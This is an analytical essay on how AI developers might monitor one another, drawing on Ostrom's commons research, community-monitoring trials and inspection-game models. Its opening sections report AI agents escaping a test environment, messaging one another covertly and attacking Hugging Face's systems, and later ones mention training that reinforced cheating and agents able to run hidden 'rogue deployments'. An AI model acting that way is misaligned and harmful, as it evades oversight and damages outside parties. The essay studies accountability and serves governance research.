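# Peer monitoring among AI developers and the accountability of monitors

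## Who watches AI developers, and what is there to watch?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, do much of their work where outsiders cannot see it. In July 2026, one such developer, OpenAI, was testing models that escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let in three researchers from two non-profit groups that study AI risk, for six days in all. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 AI agents (programs in which a model works on a task by itself) had found a way to message one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Until then, people had supposed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's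 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Peer monitoring means that those who live under a rule watch one another for breaches of it. Two fishing crews with a shared quota may do this, and two AI companies may test each other's models. A monitor is any person or body that checks whether others keep to agreed rules, which could be a peer, an industry body, an independent evaluator, a government or a company's own staff. AI developers have reason to want monitors because all of them would be worse off if one caused a disaster, yet each can gain by cutting corners unseen. A promise of restraint that nobody can check gives rivals little reason to hold back. Research on shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems found that monitoring tends to work when the monitors use the resource themselves or answer to those who do. A monitor is accountable in this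 sense if an identified group can question, correct, replace or stop paying it.

### Safety as a shared resource

It is hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, and what one user takes is no longer available to the others. In a fishery, a boat that lands an extra tonne keeps all the income from it, while the whole fleet bears the loss of breeding stock. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this pattern the tragedy of the commons in 1968. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that such resources are rarely open to everyone in practice. Communities with defined membership govern many of them by rules they made themselves, and some have done so for centuries.

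AI developers draw down a margin of safety, the amount by which people's ability to control AI models exceeds what the models can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that continuously choose a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (a flat-out race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the size of the risk depends on how far the leader has exceeded the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do. Sprinting therefore benefits the firm that does it but endangers both, like taking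 an extra tonne of fish from a shared stock. The threshold's steady rise replenishes the margin as breeding replenishes the fish. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because a single AI firm can use up the whole margin.

In this model, both firms race when the hazard is low, and each holds back out of self-interest when it is high enough. In between, either pattern can sustain itself. Which one occurs depends largely on what each firm believes about the other, and a monitor could change those beliefs.

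The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, but the public stands to lose much more and does not choose the speed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to pay for prevention when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. To the public, the commons looks more like a shared stock of something bad. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) uses the term "negative common pool resources" for such stocks, including electronic waste, which a community has to govern and reduce. Accumulated AI risk fits that description at least as well as it fits the comparison to a fishery.

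Developers also share a reputation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which set back the whole industry, including safer companies, and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, after which distrust spread from company to company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector. Even a developer that had spent heavily on safety would lose customers.

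Some of the best evidence of how strongly AI companies are pulled towards haste comes from their own employees. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter is testimony from interested parties and does not measure that pressure, but the signatories were describing their own employers.

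Competition can increase investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally led the sellers to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The provider, however, could underinvest, because it did not collect the full value of the safety it paid for. Tsoy's examples of risk are toxicity, misuse and misinformation, which customers can often notice, so the result is weak evidence about rare disasters. It does suggest that underinvestment is more of a problem among companies that train models than among those that build on them. Companies also have several motives for racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the discounting of future losses, the hazard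 that a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize itself. Of these, only the hazard imposed on others resembles a commons problem such as overfishing.

### Checking is one job among several

Holding AI companies to a rule involves writing the rule, finding out what the companies are doing, deciding whether that breaches the rule, and penalizing breaches. Monitoring is the second of these jobs. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists Ostrom's eight principles for lasting commons, with separate entries for the users' part in changing the rules, monitoring, graduated sanctions, and settling disputes.

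The Hugging Face case shows how separate these jobs can be. The visiting researchers established what the agents had done, but their brief did not include OpenAI's plans for a remedy. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI wrote this rule and was also responsible for deciding whether it applied. Nolan reported in late July that several outside experts believed the episode might have reached that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company did delay some training runs.

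Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She named standards of measurement, a channel for reporting failed checks to the people they concern, and a duty to fix what the testers find. She is right as far as formal penalties go, but information can also have some effect without a penalty. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to sway large customers and insurers, though nobody has yet had much chance to find out whether those groups would turn down the most capable model on the market because of a bad audit.

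### What a monitor would need to see

The things worth observing differ greatly in how much of them shows from outside.

| What to observe | What a monitor would ask | Trace outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | How does the model behave, and do its safeguards hold? | Strong: any customer can test it |
| Unreleased models | What can the newest models do? | Almost none before release or a leak |
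| Internal deployment | What work do models do inside the company, and with what permissions? | Almost none |
| Training runs and computing power | How large is the run, and what behaviour does it reward? | Partial: data centres are visible, the runs inside them are not |
| Security | Could a thief take the model, or could the model get out? | Little before a breach reaches somebody else |
| Incidents | What went wrong, how often and why? | Only when an outsider suffers or the company reports it |
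| Promises | Does the company do what its safety policy says? | Mixed: publications are visible, the decisions behind them are not |

Anyone with an account can put questions to a released model. This is called black-box access because the tester sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights (the numbers set during training), internal reasoning or training records. Most outside evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Black-box tests can detect that a model gives dangerous instructions, but not whether the company played down bad results from its own tests. Their findings also become outdated quickly because companies keep changing their systems after release.

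Tests of public products also miss whatever the company has not released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that an internal research model drove most of the Hugging Face attack, and no customer had ever used that model. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release, is just as hard to see from outside. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reaches two conclusions that tests of public products could not have supported. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how the companies used them. The researchers concluded that agents at work inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission, but could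 not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

Secrecy about unreleased models also affects rivals. Fudenberg and Koh added to their model a lag *L* between a firm's internal progress and the moment when others can observe it. A firm that breaks a mutual restraint can run at full speed for the whole of *L* before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*), where *g* is the rate at which the safety threshold rises, as a fraction of full speed. If the lag is six months and *g* is one half, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. A longer lag makes a breach more tempting, so restraint becomes harder to sustain.

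Outsiders can observe training runs only in part. They can estimate how much computing a data centre holds from its size and power supply, but they cannot tell how a company divides that computing between training, safety research and customers, still less what a given run teaches a model. What a run teaches can matter more than its size. OpenAI found afterwards that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model in the July attack, and that training had then reinforced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, calls for outside evaluators to examine training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, presumably with such problems in mind.

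Security failures come to light mainly when they hurt somebody who can speak up, and even then the victim may know only part of what happened. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May. A team inside the company noticed some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. The Decoder reported a later proposal for companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to deeper investigation.

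Promises can concern any of the other items in the table. Anybody can check whether a company has published a safety report it promised, but checking a pledge to stop at a certain level of danger requires knowing what the company's unreleased models can do and what its managers decided when they found out.

### Five kinds of monitor

Rival developers have the expertise to understand what they find when they monitor each other. In a mutual evaluation, two developers test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A self-regulatory body is an organisation, founded or funded by an industry, that sets rules for its members and may enforce them. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models in September 2026, according to Rubio-Licht. Independent evaluators belong to neither the companies nor the government, but some, called embedded evaluators,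 work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Governments can require access by law, and some run safety institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Whistleblowers are present or former employees who report what they have seen, and they don't need a company's invitation to do so.

Each monitor can be judged by what it can see and whom it answers to, and good access does not guarantee good accountability. The researchers who spent six days at OpenAI saw far more than most outsiders do, and took no payment for it. But they were there at the company's invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing the report, though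 it stood by the conclusions.

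## What did research on shared forests, fisheries and irrigation find about monitors?

Farmers and villagers who share water, pasture or woodland had to decide whom monitors should answer to long before AI companies did, and some of their arrangements have lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had kept a common-pool resource (CPR) productive over many generations. Their rules differed a great deal, even between neighbouring Spanish towns, but she found that they reflected eight broader "design principles". Under the fourth, monitors "actively audit CPR conditions and appropriator behavior", and they "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators". Appropriators are the people who take from the resource, such as farmers drawing water or villagers cutting firewood.

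A monitor under this principle watches both the people and the resource. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) later proposed a separate principle for each. Monitoring users means checking how much each person takes and whether they do their share of the upkeep. Monitoring the resource means checking what is left, such as the fish stock or the level of the water table. If fishing quotas are too generous, the stock can collapse even when every crew keeps to its quota. For AI developers, the equivalents would be checking what each company does and whether people's means of controlling the models still exceed what the models can do.

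In both cases, Cox and colleagues kept the requirement that monitors answer to the users. A later version of the list, in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, requires only that monitors be "at least partially accountable" to the users, which allows a monitor to also answer to a government, for example. In 1990, Ostrom called her list "quite speculative" and was not yet willing to argue that a lasting commons had to meet it.

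### Taking turns at the canal

The river Turia waters the fields around Valencia, in eastern Spain, through eight main canals. Rain is scarce there and most farms cover less than a hectare. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to settle who had a right to water, how they would share it in dry years, which officials they would elect and what fines they would impose.

When water is low, which is most of the time, it runs down each side channel and the farmers take it in order, from the head of the channel to the tail. A farmer whose turn has come opens a gate and takes as much as the crops need, as long as none is wasted. Anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives must wait for the next round, so the next farmer finds work to do near the canal as the turn approaches. From there, the farmer can easily see whether the neighbour upstream is taking too much, and the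 neighbour can just as easily see an attempt to start early. Ostrom's point is that neither makes a special trip to watch the other, because both are already there to get their own water.

The farmers also pay guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canals. The guards are supervised by the syndic, a chief executive who must own and farm land on the canal. He faces election every two or three years and can lose his job if he allots water unfairly. Anyone with a complaint about another farmer, a ditch-rider or the syndic can take it to a water court, which meets without lawyers on Thursdays outside the cathedral, in front of many onlookers. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. The farmers therefore watch the guards as well as one another, and a lapse by one watcher need not lead everyone else to cheat.

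Surviving books of fines from Castellón, an irrigated district with nearly the same organisation, give some idea of how well this worked. They list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and the accuser received a third of the fine. About 42 per cent of the offences were attempts to get water out of turn or without a right to it. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once.

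Ostrom used these books to estimate how often farmers stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If a full rotation took two weeks, each household had about 25 chances a year to steal, or 25,000 chances across all households. Some 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards surely missed some thefts, and Ostrom observed that the rate would still be remarkably low if the true number were four times as high. But that multiple is a guess. If the guards had caught only one theft in ten, the true rate would have been 8 per cent. The books are better evidence that people were watching than of how often they stole, since guards and farmers together brought more than one successful case a day.

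The fines were tiny, a few pennies at most. A farmer caught stealing in a desperate week lost some standing and a little money but remained part of the system. Ostrom thought heavy fines for a first offence would have caused resentment among people who normally kept the rules.

### Closed mountains and counted cows

Between 1600 and 1867, Japanese villages held about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common. Ostrom drew on Margaret McKean's research into three of these villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. The villagers gathered timber, thatch, fodder and firewood on the mountain only in set periods, and a headman announced when the harvest of each product could begin. This made a guard's job much simpler, because anyone on a closed mountain was breaking the rules and the guard didn't have to work out how much that person had cut.

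Most of the villages hired "detectives", who patrolled daily on horseback in pairs. In some places this was among the most prestigious jobs open to a young man, and in others all eligible men took turns at it. One village had no detectives and let anybody report an offender. A detective who caught someone could demand cash and sake on the spot and keep them. The village also confiscated the harvest, and the offender had to pay to get tools and horses back. Penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence, up to ostracism and, rarely, banishment.

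Some harvests needed no detective. When one village cut its winter fodder, each household sent one adult. They lined up at one end of their zone and advanced together, so the whole line would notice anyone cutting extra. They swung their sickles in step, partly to avoid injuries. Afterwards they tied the grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

The Swiss village of Törbel had a similar arrangement for its summer pasture. A rule of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. The villagers already had to count the cows, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent, and they could use the same count to see who had exceeded the limit. The official who enforced the rule kept half of each fine.

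In all these places, monitoring took little effort, largely because of the rules people had chosen. Users who could change their own rules could drop those that were hard to check. They also had reason to do some of the monitoring themselves, since a farmer who sees that the neighbours are following the rules learns that it is safe to keep following them too.

In two recorded crises, Japanese villages departed from ordinary monitoring. During the depression of the 1930s, villagers in one of McKean's cases went onto the commons at night and cut down trees above the permitted size. The inspectors saw some of this but kept quiet, out of sympathy and because they believed the trouble would pass without ruining the forest. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, by contrast, a single breach of the dikes could have done great harm, and the guards were as tempted as everyone else. So all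 the adult men patrolled together every night and watched one another until the emergency ended.

### Do accountable monitors go with better results?

Ostrom built her principles from arrangements that had survived. Such a sample cannot show how many communities had accountable monitors and still ruined their forests, though she also compared the successes with some failures. Cox and colleagues drew on a wider sample, collecting 91 studies published after her book and identifying 77 cases, each a community or group of communities that managed a resource. They recorded whether the management in each case had lasted or failed and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the original researcher had not provided enough information.

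| What the researchers found | Management succeeded | Management failed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors present | 32 | 10 |
| Monitors absent | 3 | 18 |
| Monitors accountable to users, or users themselves | 27 | 1 |
| Monitors not accountable to users | 2 | 8 |

Communities with monitors succeeded in 32 of 42 cases, compared with only 3 of 21 for those without. The pattern is even stronger for accountability. Of the 38 cases with enough information, 35 fit Ostrom's principle on the accountability of monitors, the highest ratio for any principle or part-principle that Cox and colleagues tested. The ten failures among communities with monitors also suggest that appointing monitors is not enough.

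Only half of the 77 cases contained usable information about accountability, and just nine of those were failures, so a few more failed communities with accountable guards would change the result. Field researchers may also be more inclined to describe how well guards serve villagers when the commons is thriving. Cox and colleagues followed the original researchers' judgements even where their own impressions differed, which kept out their own bias but not the original researchers'.

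Gautam and Shivakoti's research on two forests in Nepal offers some support for making monitors accountable to users, but also shows how hard it is to prove that this works. Around Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them through contributions from every household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no such role, and people were cutting too much by the end of the study. But the municipality of Dhulikhel had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, and even guards who answered to the villagers might have struggled to enforce that ban.

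Gibson, Williams and Ostrom used data on 178 groups of forest users, collected by an international research programme that follows the same methods in each country. They classed a group's enforcement as frequent or sporadic according to how regularly its members monitored one another and punished rule-breaking. In their main comparison, 30 of 50 groups with frequent enforcement reported a good trend in their forest, against 25 of 88 with sporadic enforcement. The difference held whether or not a group's members cooperated a great deal in other ways.

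The link between frequent enforcement and a good trend in forest condition nearly disappeared among groups with a formal organisation, meaning that they held meetings and had officials. Of these groups, 65 per cent of those with frequent enforcement reported a good trend, compared with 56 per cent of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. When the researchers put all their factors into a single regression, which covered only 71 groups, none was statistically significant, although enforcement came closest. The users had also judged the condition of their own forests, and people who patrol a forest regularly may see it differently from people who don't. The enforcement measure combined watching with punishing, so it cannot separate their effects.

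*Forest commons and local enforcement* uses data from the same programme in nine countries and reports a strong, positive but complex link between local enforcement and the chance that a forest regenerates. The link remained after controlling for group size, forest size and the forest's commercial importance, which makes some rival explanations less likely. Because the two results share a data source, they are not fully independent.

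None of these comparisons can establish that monitoring caused the good results. Gibson and colleagues acknowledged that a forest's condition might shape the rules instead of the other way round. Villagers may take more trouble over a forest that is still worth protecting, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is. Or they may hire guards because the forest is in trouble, which would make monitoring look less effective than it is. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Agrawal and Chhatre of 95 community forests in India, in which forests with guards were in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre concluded that poor condition had led the villagers to hire them. Trust could also explain some of the good results attributed to patrols, because neighbours who trust one another may find it easier both to spare the forest and to organise patrols.

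### Trials in six countries

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random which communities start monitoring. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues did this in six countries at once in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
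|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Urban surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In each country the researchers' partners, usually non-profit groups, trained local monitors and paid them to report on the resource for a year or slightly more. Residents then received the findings through fliers, posters or meetings. Purohit, who summarised the trials in a brief, notes that the researchers checked the results with physical measurements, such as those of deforestation, water pollutants and wells' electricity use. These measurements are stronger evidence than users' own accounts of their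 forest's condition.

Monitoring reduced use of the resource and made people better informed about it and more satisfied with it, but Slough and colleagues describe the effects as modest. The effects were largest where overuse had been worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of damaging behaviour and willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, which the researchers attribute to differences in the countries' existing institutions.

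In five countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities kept up their monitoring in every quarter of the year. The exception was Brazil, where few communities took up monitoring and the number fell as the year went on. The local partner had a weaker presence there, and the measuring instruments did not work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were less likely to take part where their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. Groundwater is also difficult to observe, and these communities had not monitored it before.

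These trials are the best evidence that monitoring itself changes behaviour, and they show that outsiders can start it. But the monitoring came with training, payments and usually workshops, which may explain some of the effect. The trials also compared monitoring only with its absence. None compared guards who answered to the users with guards who answered to somebody else, so the claim that accountable monitors do better than unaccountable ones still rests on the case studies and the correlations.

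### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

All this evidence comes from communities that manage a natural resource. Cox and colleagues did not examine larger systems and said they could not settle whether the principles apply to them. They thought several plausibly would, and named fair sharing of costs and benefits, ways to resolve conflicts, participation in making the rules, and the nesting of small institutions within larger ones, but not monitoring. Whether monitoring would work among AI developers depends on how far they share the conditions that made it work in these communities.

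Irrigation farmers in Valencia could see when a gate was open, and the farmer next in line for water had a reason to be there. A frontier AI developer has no comparable view of its rivals' unreleased models or internal deployment. Its situation is closer to that of groundwater users in Brazil, where nobody could see the water level fall without instruments and many communities never used any.

Developers could still copy the villages by choosing rules that are easy to check. The Japanese villages closed the whole mountain, so a guard needed to know only the date. An agreement to leave a particular data centre idle for a month would be similarly easy to check, since a large drop in its power use would be hard to fake. An agreement to train only models that the company considers safe is much harder to check, because the monitor would have to see inside the training run and then assess the company's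 view of what is safe.

However, simple rules can forbid things that people have good reason to do. A former detective in Hirano told McKean that he once found about thirty people on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They needed poles for their vegetable trellises and thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school. A blanket halt in AI development would also stop harmless work, and companies that thought it badly timed would have a similar complaint.

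AI developers have an advantage in that only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas Castellón had to keep track of about 1,000 households. These companies are also well known to one another and rich enough to pay for expert monitors. But village commons could limit who had a share. Törbel's articles of 1483 gave an outsider who bought land in the village no right to the common pasture, and Japanese households could not split in two to claim a second share. Nobody can refuse entry to a new AI developer that has the money, chips and staff, and restraint among the existing developers would make entry more attractive.

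It is also uncertain how long today's AI developers will keep dealing with one another. A farmer in Valencia could expect to have the same neighbours at the next irrigation rotation, and probably for life. Ostrom warned that where outsiders can freely take from a shared resource, its users may discount the future so heavily that they act as if they will meet only once. A company has a similar reason to ignore what its rivals may do to it later if it believes that the first to build a very powerful AI system will win permanently.

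Cox and colleagues report Singleton and Taylor's argument that Ostrom's successful cases worked because each was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". AI developers are vulnerable to one another in one sense, since a disaster at one could ruin the business of all. But they are much less exposed to the everyday pressures of a village, where a thief had to keep living among the people he had robbed.

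The villagers could learn from frequent small failures. Castellón recorded more than 400 offences a year, none of which could empty the river, and over the centuries such communities could try a rule, see it fail and change it. AI development also produces many small failures, such as models that cheat on tasks or escape test environments, but people learn much less from them when nobody outside the company hears about them. A shared record of incidents would partly serve the same purpose as the Castellón fine books, although models change so quickly that a lesson about one may not apply to the next.

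Ostrom recognised that how much rule-breaking a group can tolerate depends on how much harm a single breach can do. A few stolen turns at the canal were bearable, but in Shiwa, where one broken dike could have been ruinous, the villagers stopped relying on ordinary guards and had every man watch every other. If a single reckless AI training run could cause a catastrophe that allows no second attempt, Shiwa is the better model for AI. It is also more discouraging, because that level of vigilance was exhausting and the village had to sustain it only until the drought ended.

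The comparison with AI development is weakest on who gets hurt. When a ditch-rider in Valencia ignores a theft, the farmers who pay him go short of water, so a guard who serves his employers well also protects the resource. Ostrom limited her analysis to such cases, in which the users' actions had no significant effect on outsiders. AI development does affect outsiders significantly, and the public has no part in hiring or dismissing the monitors. If developers as a group accept more risk than the public would, a monitor who serves them faithfully will allow that risk.

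The silent inspectors of the 1930s show how this might happen without corruption. They ignored rule-breaking because they sympathised with their neighbours and judged that the forest would recover. They were entitled to take that chance, since they and their neighbours would have borne most of the loss. AI experts who monitor their peers may well feel the same sympathy for a colleague under pressure, but they would be risking other people's safety.

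Many arrangements in AI also give monitors less independence than the farmers' ditch-riders had. The ditch-riders answered to all the farmers on the canal, and no single farmer could dismiss one for reporting him. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident needed an invitation from the company they were examining. If developers jointly appointed and paid their monitors, a company under inspection would have less power over them. This would be worthwhile because it would help protect developers from one another, but the public would still have no say.

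Of the six field trials, the Chinese one most resembles the public's situation with AI. Industry was one of the polluters, and the findings went to people who lived beside the water. The researchers also tested sending the findings to the government, which had powers over polluters that the residents lacked. The equivalent for AI would be to make monitors answer at least partly to people who bear the risk but do not build the models, through a government or another body that can act for them.

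## Why would a rival bother to monitor, and when does monitoring deter?

A farmer in Valencia waiting for water could watch the neighbour upstream with almost no effort, but an AI developer that wants to check on a rival has to take engineers off its own work. Economists analyse this kind of choice with the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on an inspection.

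Suppose a developer gains *g* by breaking a rule and loses *F* if a monitor catches it. Each inspection costs the monitor *c* and detects any breach with probability *d*. Catching a breach is worth *b* to the monitor. Both sides choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other.

If inspections are worthwhile when the developer is breaking the rule, and the penalty is large enough to deter a developer who expects to be inspected, neither side can settle into always doing the same thing. If the monitor always inspected, the developer would keep the rule and the inspections would be wasted. If the monitor then stopped, the developer would start breaking the rule and inspections would be worthwhile again. The equilibrium is therefore mixed. The monitor inspects with probability *p*, the developer breaks the rule with probability *q*, and neither would gain by changing strategy.

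For the developer, breaking the rule brings a gain of *g* and an expected loss of *pdF*. These balance when

*p* = *g* / (*dF*).

For the monitor, an inspection costs *c* and brings an expected gain of *qdb*. These balance when

*q* = *c* / (*db*).

Let *g* = 10, *F* = 40, *d* = 0.5, *c* = 2 and *b* = 10. Then *p* = 10 / (0.5 × 40) = 0.5 and *q* = 2 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.4. The monitor inspects half the time, and the developer breaks the rule 40 per cent of the time. This doesn't require anyone to choose at random. With many developers, *q* can be the share of them breaking the rule at any moment.

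| Change to the example | Inspection rate *p* | Violation rate *q* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fine doubled to 80 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Monitor's gain raised to 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of detection raised to 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

### Fines and the monitor's own stake

Doubling the fine does not change the violation rate in this model. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's equilibrium behaviour depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. A larger fine makes developers more cautious at first, but inspections then catch fewer breaches, so the monitor inspects less until breaking the rule is as tempting as before. Raising the monitor's gain from 10 to 40 does lower the violation rate, because the monitor is then willing to inspect even when breaches are rare.

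Fines still matter in two ways. If *F* were below 20 in the example, the developer would break the rule even if it expected an inspection every time, because inspections detect violations only half the time. Above that level, a larger fine achieves the same compliance with fewer inspections.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more than it predicts. The paradox also depends on perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise. *Finite Population Dynamics* replaces them with an evolutionary model of a finite population and finds that the paradox no longer holds.

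*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a paper on tax evasion, objects that the two sides' payoffs are not independent. This matters wherever the monitor receives part of the fine, as accusers did in Castellón. If the monitor in the example kept a quarter of each fine, *b* would be 10 when the fine was 40 and 20 when it was 80. Doubling the fine would cut the violation rate from 0.4 to 0.2.

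So the claim that fines don't deter is too strong, but the point about the monitor's stake still holds. By monitoring a rival, an AI developer might avoid a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, stop the rival from gaining an unfair lead, or win over some of the rival's customers. But because developers share a reputation, exposing a rival's breach may also hurt the developer that exposes it. A developer that is committing the same breach has even less reason to monitor.

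Deterrence also depends on whether the monitor gains from catching breaches or from there being none. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* finds that when an inspector can commit in advance to how often it will inspect, giving it stronger incentives can lead to more crime. This could happen with the numbers above. A monitor that commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time deters every breach, but spends about 1 per round on inspections and never collects a reward. If it commits to slightly less than half, the developer always breaks the rule, and the monitor makes an average profit of about 1.5 per round. A monitor whose income comes from rewards would therefore prefer the breaches to continue. A rival that loses 10 from every breach it fails to catch would lose about 8.5 per round if they continued, so it would choose to deter them.

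The basic game assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, care only about their average gain and play once. It also assumes that the monitor reports truthfully, and that a penalty follows every breach the monitor catches and never falls on a developer that has kept the rule. Among AI developers, the assumption about the penalty is perhaps the weakest, because rivals have no power to fine one another. The loss would have to come from customers, a government or the rivals' own retaliation.

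### When everyone benefits and one company pays

If catching a breach is worth 40 and the monitor gets all of it, the violation rate is 0.1. Now suppose five peers share the 40 equally, but whichever of them inspects still bears the whole cost of 2. A catch then brings the inspector only 8, and the violation rate rises to 2 / (0.5 × 8) = 0.5. At rates between 0.1 and 0.5, no peer has enough reason to inspect, even though an inspection would be worth more to the group than it costs.

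This is the second-order dilemma. The developers adopt a rule because each would otherwise leave restraint to the others, and then each leaves enforcement to the others. If the five peers decide separately whether to inspect, the violation rate is higher still, at about 0.63, because an inspector sometimes finds only what another would have found anyway. With ten peers, each one's share is 4, so an inspection breaks even only when a breach is certain. With more than ten, nobody inspects, so it helps that so few companies train the most capable models.

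Sharing the cost as well as the benefit would solve this part of the problem. If each of the five paid 0.4 towards every inspection, the violation rate would fall back to 0.1. In practice this means hiring somebody to inspect on behalf of the group, as the farmers of Valencia did with their ditch-riders. But a hired inspector does not share in the 40, and may take the fee without inspecting carefully.

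### Making peers liable for one another

A peer also has a stronger interest in monitoring when it is liable for what it fails to prevent. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, used this idea to explain the success of the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to groups of about five farmers. The members chose one another and were jointly responsible for repayment, and none could borrow again until the group had repaid its existing loans. About 2 per cent of the bank's loans defaulted, compared with 60 to 70 per cent at some other lenders. Stiglitz credited peer monitoring with much of this difference, but his paper is theoretical and does not separate the effect of monitoring from that of the bank's other practices.

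In Stiglitz's model, a borrower can choose a safe project or a risky one. The risky project pays more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail, and a borrower who goes bankrupt leaves the bank with the loss. The bank cannot see which project the borrower has chosen, but a neighbour can. The bank therefore offers a larger loan at a lower interest rate to anyone whose neighbour agrees to pay part of the debt if the borrower defaults. This moves some risk from the bank to people who are less able to bear it, but Stiglitz showed that the borrowers could still be better off.

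Stiglitz assumed that the neighbours would choose together between safe and risky projects and, if they chose risky ones, agree to keep quiet about it. Joint liability works in this model because it makes the safe choice more attractive to the pair. This is encouraging for AI, where developers might be reluctant to report their peers but could still put pressure on them in private.

Suppose that each of the five developers in the earlier example also expected to owe 10 for every breach the group failed to catch. A catch would then be worth 18 to the inspector instead of 8, and the violation rate would fall from 0.5 to about 0.22. But if AI developers had to pay whenever somebody discovered a breach, they would have a reason to avoid discovering breaches. The payment would have to depend on something outsiders can see for themselves, such as an incident that harms another company, just as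 a bank can notice a missed repayment without help from the neighbours.

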